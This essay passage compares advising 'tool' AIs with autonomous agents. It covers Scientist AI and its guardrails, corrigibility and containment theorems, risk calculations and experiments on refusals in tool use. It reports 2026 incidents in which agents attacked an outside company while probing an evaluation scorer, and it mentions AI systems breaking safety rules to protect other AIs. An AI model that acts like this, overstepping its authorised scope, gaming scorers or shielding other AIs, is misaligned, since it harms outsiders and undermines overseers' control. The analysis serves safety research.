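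Both designs are meant to work even if the oracle is an arbitrarily intelligent agent whose goal is to escape. Karnofsky denied that his tool was anything like such an agent. But the lesson about scoring applies to tools too, because rewarding a system for accurate public predictions can favour self-fulfilling ones even if nobody intended it.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed plan for a powerful advising tool, a *Scientist AI* that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part, the world model, generates theories to explain the data. The other, the inference machine, uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. It keeps no memory from one question to the next.

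The training aims at the *Bayesian posterior*, which weights each theory $T$ by how plausible it was to begin with and how well it predicted the data $D$:

$$P(T\mid D)\propto P(D\mid T)\,P(T)$$

Suppose the data leave a 90% chance that a drug is harmless and a 10% chance that it kills half the people who take it. A system that averages over both theories should report a 5% risk of death. A program that used only the most likely theory would report no risk. Averaging therefore gives the user some protection against side effects that the most likely theory does not predict.

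The claimed guarantee is that each question has one correct probability given the world model, and that the training objective has a single best solution. At that solution, the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the reader. More computing power should bring the system closer to the solution and so make it safer, but the guarantee holds only in the limit, which a real system never quite reaches. As a further precaution, users can ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence, much as with the counterfactual oracle.

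Scientist AI also treats whether somebody wrote a sentence and whether it is true as separate questions. Language models learn to continue text written by people, who sometimes lie and usually want to survive. Developers then often reward the models for answers that people like. Bengio and his co-authors think both kinds of training can produce goals that nobody specified. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, even though doing so doesn't help with the user's task.

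Even according to the 2025 proposal, somebody could use a wrapper loop to turn a Scientist AI into an agent. Preventing that would take technical safeguards, security and laws.

#### The argument for safety

LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, later published a more formal argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires *consequence-invariant* training, which can reward the predictor for matching a fixed set of evidence, but never for what happens when people use its predictions. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. A separate *guardrail* withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

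The LawZero design also handles self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of dying if a tool tells him 90%, because he gives up on treatment, and a 10% chance if it tells him 10%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. Instead, a program outside the predictor chooses by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lower risk of harm. This works for the patient, provided somebody has specified the harm.

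That proviso raises part of Armstrong's objection again. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough here, because only the guardrail uses it and training never optimises against it.

Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the harm above a set threshold even with the guardrail in place:

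$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Before any training, the possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training multiplies this share by no more than 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

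They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because the disasters they consider require many errors that fit together. If a disaster takes 20 false reassurances, and an untrained predictor has a 1 in 10 chance of giving each one, the chance of all 20 is 1 in $10^{20}$. But that figure is right only if the errors are independent, and one misunderstanding could cause all of them.

They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points toward dangerous predictors. The theorem assumes a limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$ but doesn't prove that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. Consequence-invariance also doesn't prevent every kind of steering. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down at random, and the published predictions influence which way it goes. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat 5 and −5 alike, so it can't steer the number toward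 5 from both sides, but it can still steer it toward 0.

#### Honest answers and true answers

Another objection is that we can't train directly for honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which matches what the system believes. A sufficiently capable and knowledgeable system will be truthful if it is honest. But developers can only reward answers they can check, and a system trained this way may still be dishonest in situations unlike those in its training. This is a serious problem for an advising tool, since people most need its advice on questions they can't check.

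LawZero replies that a Scientist AI has to put its reasons into ordinary language and give a probability for each step. Reaching a false conclusion through plausible steps would then usually involve an inconsistency, which the training penalises. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem, because the system might have beliefs that it can't express in words.

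The paper's argument also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes due to missing data, deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, groups of interacting predictors, or agents that people build around a predictor. If a doctor loses patients because the data omitted a side effect, that is a case of misdirection, and no guarantee of honesty would have saved those patients. The paper also sets out requirements for turning ordinary text into labelled claims but doesn't give a finished method for doing so.

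*AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system, where it makes an agent safer but doesn't replace it. For example, an agent might propose installing a software patch, and Scientist AI would estimate the consequences. The system would still need independent verification and operational controls.

### What executing systems did in 2026

In 2026, AI systems took actions that nobody had authorised while working on tasks that people had set them. In August, METR reported that agents had attacked an outside company during an OpenAI evaluation. METR thought the agents were probably trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

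These cases are strong evidence that an executing system may use means its user wouldn't accept, even when a person sets its goal. People chose the tasks and, as far as anyone has reported, didn't want the harm. We can't tell from the incidents whether the systems had goals of their own. They may have tried to learn how the scorer works in order to complete the assigned task, which would make the attack a case of misdirection. They may also have acted from a general drive to score well that they acquired in training, in which case they weren't tools in the strict sense.

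The evidence about tools that give advice is much less direct. A tool with the same planner might have proposed the same steps, but a person could have refused them. That person would have been more likely to notice a problem if the plan described the steps clearly and the tool's training had not rewarded it for winning approval.

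## What a proof of equal risk would have to show

The person who demanded a theorem in the 2012 thread wanted proof that tools are mathematically equivalent to agents, and therefore just as dangerous. Such a proof would first need a definition of "just as dangerous."

### Four meanings of equal risk

Two AI systems could be equal in risk in any of these senses:

- The worst outcome that either could cause is the same.
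- A catastrophe is equally likely with either.
- The expected loss is the same, counting how bad each outcome is as well as how likely it is.
- People need the same safeguards against both.

Two systems can be equally dangerous by one measure and not by another. If both could kill everyone, they have the same worst outcome, even if the chance is 1% for one and 20% for the other. Two systems could also each have a 10% chance of catastrophe, where one catastrophe is a tyranny that destroys half the value of the future and the other is extinction. The expected losses are then 5% and 10% of that value. Even two systems with the same expected loss may need different safeguards, since vetting users doesn't help against an AI with a bad goal of its own.

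If a tool can do whatever an agent can, somebody could in principle order it to cause any catastrophe that the agent could cause. Equal capability therefore implies at most that the worst outcomes are equally bad, and we can't infer from it how likely anyone is to give such an order. Even the worst outcomes may differ if the tool only gives advice, because people take time to carry out its plans.

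Yudkowsky came closest to claiming that the safeguards are the same. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he wrote that he would want mostly the same team to build a planning tool that doesn't modify itself as to build an agent. Both projects need a predictive model of the world and a way to find the user inside that model. He said that denying this was like thinking an expert in optimising orange sales couldn't optimise banana sales. His claim is plausible, but a team can have the right skills for two projects even if one is much more dangerous than the other.

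### Why "if and only if" was wrong

Let $R_U$ be the risk from a user who has the AI's abilities at her command, $R_T$ the risk from the tool in her hands, and $R_A$ the risk from the agent. The claim that the tool is no safer than its user is

$$R_T\ge R_U$$

If the tool is also safer than the agent, then $R_U\le R_T<R_A$. The tool is therefore safer only if the user is less dangerous than the agent.

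The can-opener commenter first wrote "if and only if", but the "if" doesn't follow. Suppose the risk from the user is 2%, the risk from the agent is 20%, and the risk from the tool is 30% because it often misunderstands orders. The user is far more trustworthy than the agent, and the tool is no safer than the user, yet the tool is more dangerous than the agent.

For the "if" to hold in every case, the tool must add no risk, so that $R_T=R_U$. In a particular case, the added risk only has to be smaller than the gap between the user's risk and the agent's, which is 18 percentage points here. The commenter later wrote "only if", which keeps the half of the claim that logically follows.

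### The claim as a proposition

The full claim might be that a tool AI that can modify itself at its user's direction carries the same risk as an agent AI with the same abilities, if the user is exactly as dangerous as the agent. A proof would need four lemmas.

| Lemma | What it rules out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Equal capability: the tool can bring about whatever the agent can | A tool that is safer because it is weaker | Proved for executing tools, almost by definition; for advising tools, proved only for idealised agents, and false if speed counts |
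| Preserved obedience: every successor still serves the user | A tool that turns into an agent | Open for realistic systems |
| No added misdirection: the tool does no harm that the user didn't intend | A tool that is more dangerous than its user | Refuted as a general claim |
| Idle controls: approval and stopping make no difference | A tool that is safer because people can refuse or halt | Refuted as a general claim; open how much difference they make in practice |

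If the tool is as capable as the agent and human controls on it are useless, it is no safer than its user. It is also no more dangerous if it stays obedient and is not misdirected. Showing only that the tool is *at least* as dangerous as the agent usually doesn't require the two lemmas about obedience and misdirection, because a tool that stops obeying or misreads its orders is usually worse. (A dictator's tool is an exception, because its disobedience might reduce the danger.) The proof must still show that human controls are useless, which is the hardest part to defend.

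The fatal answer to the patient who wanted a cheap cure refutes the lemma on misdirection, because one example of a tool harming a well-meaning user is enough to refute it. Making the tool more obedient wouldn't necessarily prevent such harm. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies a game in which an AI can act at once, shut itself down, or wait for a person to approve its action or switch it off. An AI is *corrigible* if it accepts shutdown, doesn't interfere with the switch, and otherwise pursues its assigned goal. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. A corrigible AI can do harm on average, for instance if its overseer approves everything, and an AI that ignores the switch can do good.

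Nayebi also proves that a vigilant overseer makes a difference. Suppose a hospital's tool proposes treatment plans, half worth 10 points to the patients and half worth −20, and rejecting a plan is worth 0. If the staff approve every plan, patients lose 5 points per plan on average. If the staff can recognise the bad plans and reject them, patients gain 5. If the staff can't tell the plans apart but know the odds, they reject them all, and patients get 0. As long as the staff reject any plan that looks worse than nothing on the evidence they have, and their estimates are right on average, the tool doesn't leave the patients worse off.

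This proof rules out harm on average by assuming that people can refuse. So anyone who argues that approval makes no difference can't also use the proof to show that the tool adds no misdirection. The proof is weakest where the staff can't estimate what a plan will do, as with a protein that nobody can check by reading its sequence.

### What computability theory proves

Several mathematical results concern whether anyone could check an AI for harm or disobedience. The best known comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They define the *harming problem*: given any program and any input, decide whether running the program on that input will harm humans. They prove that no algorithm can solve it in every case, using Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever halt. The argument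 goes like this:

1. Suppose an inspector program always solves the harming problem correctly.
2. Take any program T and any input. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T halts.
4. The inspector's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in general, so the inspector can't exist.

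For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and halt when it finds one. To judge a program that runs this search and then releases a virus, the inspector would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

Alfonseca and his co-authors assume that a superintelligence can run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm could contain it in every case.

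The theorem doesn't show whether tools or agents are riskier, because it applies equally to an agent and to an executing tool that can run any program. It also doesn't establish how probable harm is. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people are confident enough to use their phones. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they accept that approximate checks could have a very small error rate.

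*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, objects that engineers want to check particular programs, not all possible ones. A program that prints one harmless sentence and stops, for example, is easy to predict. Designers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is a good answer for a fixed tool, but a tool that rewrites itself will run programs that nobody has seen yet, so its designers would have to restrict the rewrites as well.

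### Checking a successor in advance

The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends this kind of result to self-modification, which it treats as a rule that turns one program into the next. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and some further technical conditions hold, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will alter its safety. Gumbau Mezquita notes that this doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

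The preprint also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can be permanently certified as safe. That holds at most for unrestricted self-modification. A rule that only replaces safe programs with other safe programs doesn't meet the theorem's condition, and a system could keep changing forever under such a rule.

We can construct such rules. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that if we start with components that provably have some property, and combine them only by operations that preserve it, we can build infinitely many systems that all have it. A hospital could let its tool choose successors only from this set. Somebody would still have to state the property precisely, and the set might not contain a good treatment planner.

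The same paper describes a formal difference between a tool and an agent. If a program always finishes, a second program can check each output and replace any bad one with a harmless default. But if someone puts the first program in an outer loop, the loop may never end, and a guarantee about single outputs may not cover the whole run. Outputs that are safe separately can be harmful together, just as two harmless drugs might be lethal in combination. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps, which makes it possible in principle to check the whole run. This is a reason to have a tool improve itself for a limited number of steps rather than indefinitely.

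Nayebi comes closest to proving that obedience survives. In his design, an AI's priorities are, in order, to wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. Over $T$ rounds, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most

$$\varepsilon\, C\,\frac{\gamma^{-T}-1}{\gamma^{-1}-1}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures errors in learning the priorities and in planning, $C$ gets smaller as the priorities get further apart, and $\gamma$ is how much the AI values each round compared with the one before.

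The theorem's conditions are very restrictive. Each safety priority has to outweigh anything the AI might gain in later rounds. Under the paper's definitions, this requires $\gamma$ to be below 1/9, so the AI hardly plans ahead. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the fraction in the formula is 111 for three rounds and 11,111 for five, so the bound soon becomes useless unless the errors are tiny. The design also stipulates that every AI the system creates inherits the same priorities. For a tool that rewrites itself, somebody needs to prove that this happens.

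Yudkowsky wrote in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that proving self-modification stable doesn't guarantee safety, and that most goals that look plausible at first would still be fatal if an AI kept them forever. He thinks "proving the right thing" matters most.

The right claim about risk is hard to state mathematically. In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky suggested a tool version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. The program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it and answer questions about it, but never carry it out. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's formula can score only what the machine senses, not the state of the world outside. A hospital could give it the goal of making the monitors show healthy patients, but not the goal of making the patients healthy. A theorem about risk has the same problem, because harm is part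 of the world outside the machine.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a tool has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse and a 3% chance through misdirection. There is also a 10% chance that it turns into an agent, either because somebody adds a wrapper loop or because a modification ends its obedience. An agent has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so this route adds 10% of 20%, or 2%. If the three risks are independent, the total is

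$$1-0.98\times0.97\times0.98\approx 6.8\%$$

The tool is then about a third as likely as the agent to cause a catastrophe, even though its worst outcome may be just as bad. If the tool is certain to turn into an agent, the total becomes

$$1-0.98\times0.97\times0.80\approx 24\%$$

This is higher than the agent's 20% because the risks of misuse and misdirection come on top of the agent's own.

Assuming the risks are independent makes little difference. A careless user might be more likely both to give a bad order and to add a wrapper loop, but the first total must still lie between 3%, the largest single risk, and 7%, the sum of all the risks.

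The comparison depends mainly on the chance of conversion. With the other figures fixed, the tool becomes as dangerous as the agent when that chance reaches about 79%. A higher probability of misuse could also make the risks equal, but it would have to rise from 2% to about 16%.

Repeated self-modification can raise the chance of conversion that far. Suppose each change has a 0.1% chance of ending the tool's obedience, and a disobedient tool is as dangerous as the agent. A hundred changes then give roughly the 10% chance in the example, and about 1,570 give 79%. If the risk per change is 1%, about 157 changes are enough to reach 79%. A run limited to ten changes stays well below all these counts, but a standing order to keep making changes eventually exceeds them.

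These totals are probabilities of catastrophe, so they don't measure expected loss. If misuse and misdirection would each destroy half the value of the future, and a catastrophe caused by an agent would destroy all of it, the tool's expected loss at a 10% chance of conversion is about 4.5% of that value, compared with 20% for the agent. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction would estimate a higher loss for the tool.

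### Yudkowsky's separate risk gradients

Yudkowsky wanted people to assess the features of a design separately. He used the phrase *risk gradient* for how much the danger changes along one dimension, and in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* he listed these:

- whether the AI modifies itself
- whether it makes plans for people to carry out or carries out its own
- whether it needs human approval

He thought anyone deciding to build a planning tool should understand all of these, especially what people gain by routing plans through a human. He admitted he hadn't made much progress on defining that gain precisely.

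If each of the three features is either present or absent, there are eight possible designs. Karnofsky's adviser and a self-improving agent differ in all three, so we can't tell which feature matters by comparing only those two. The self-modifying tool in the can-opener argument could be any of four designs, depending on who carries out the plans and whether anyone approves them. These last two features are separate because people can carry out a plan without really approving it.

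The effects of self-modification and human review on risk may not add up. Suppose self-modification without approval raises the risk by 10 percentage points, but reviewers would catch nine in ten of the dangerous changes. If they had to approve each change, self-modification would add only about 1 point. So an estimate of the danger of self-modification has to specify who reviews the changes.

It is also unclear what counts as self-modification. Yudkowsky argued that a tool able to find better solutions to the Rubik's Cube than people have would need to do original computer science and write its own programs. People did this without changing their brains. A tool banned from modifying itself could write a better planner and run it as a separate program, with much the same result as if it had modified itself.

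### Experiments that would help

Experimenters can compare how today's models behave when they advise and when they act, though no laboratory can measure the chance that a superintelligent tool causes a catastrophe. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five models with publicly available weights on matched versions of the same harmful requests. In one version the model could only chat. In another it could call software functions to do things such as place a trade or change a student's grade. Twenty fixed rules determined which calls were unsafe.

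| Model | Did not refuse in chat | Unsafe call when it could act | Unsafe call, among requests it refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24% | 29% | 23% |
| Command R 7B | 33% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 17% | 13% |

The last column shows that a model's refusals in chat are a poor guide to its actions. It doesn't show that acting is worse overall, because it leaves out requests that the model failed to refuse in chat. Mistral, Command R and Gemma failed to refuse harmful requests in chat more often than they made unsafe calls. But the two rates measure different things, since somebody still has to act on a harmful answer in chat, and some models rarely act at all. Command R called a function for only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe.

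The versions for acting also named specific functions, which the chat versions didn't, so some of the difference may come from the wording. Instructions mattered too, as Gemma's figure in the last column fell from 25% under neutral instructions to 3% with explicit safety reminders.

Related work suggests how to separate these influences. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between telling a model that it is an autonomous assistant, giving it access to functions, and having it use them. It counts a response as a refusal only if the model objects to the harm, not if it merely lacks the means to comply. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text refused fewer harmful requests when they used software tools. Repeating the original request before the final answer partly restored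 the refusals, so part of the reason may be that the request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate.

A better test of the 2012 claim would give one model the same goals in the same simulated hospital, under three arrangements:

- It reports a plan, and people decide whether to carry it out.
- It carries out the plan itself, but waits for approval at each step.
- It carries out the plan without approval.

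The experimenters would then repeat all three arrangements after a bounded improvement run to see what self-modification adds to each. They would compare the first two arrangements to estimate the effect of routing plans through people, and the last two to estimate the effect of approval. Half the goals should be harmless and half harmful, so the experimenters can measure misdirection and misuse separately.

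About 100 runs per arrangement would usually be enough to distinguish a 7% failure rate from a 20% one, but distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% would take more than 23,000. Testing obedience also takes many trials. If 3,000 changes produced no loss of obedience, experimenters could be 95% confident that the risk per change was below 0.1%. This assumes that every change carried the same risk and that the model didn't behave better because it recognised the test.
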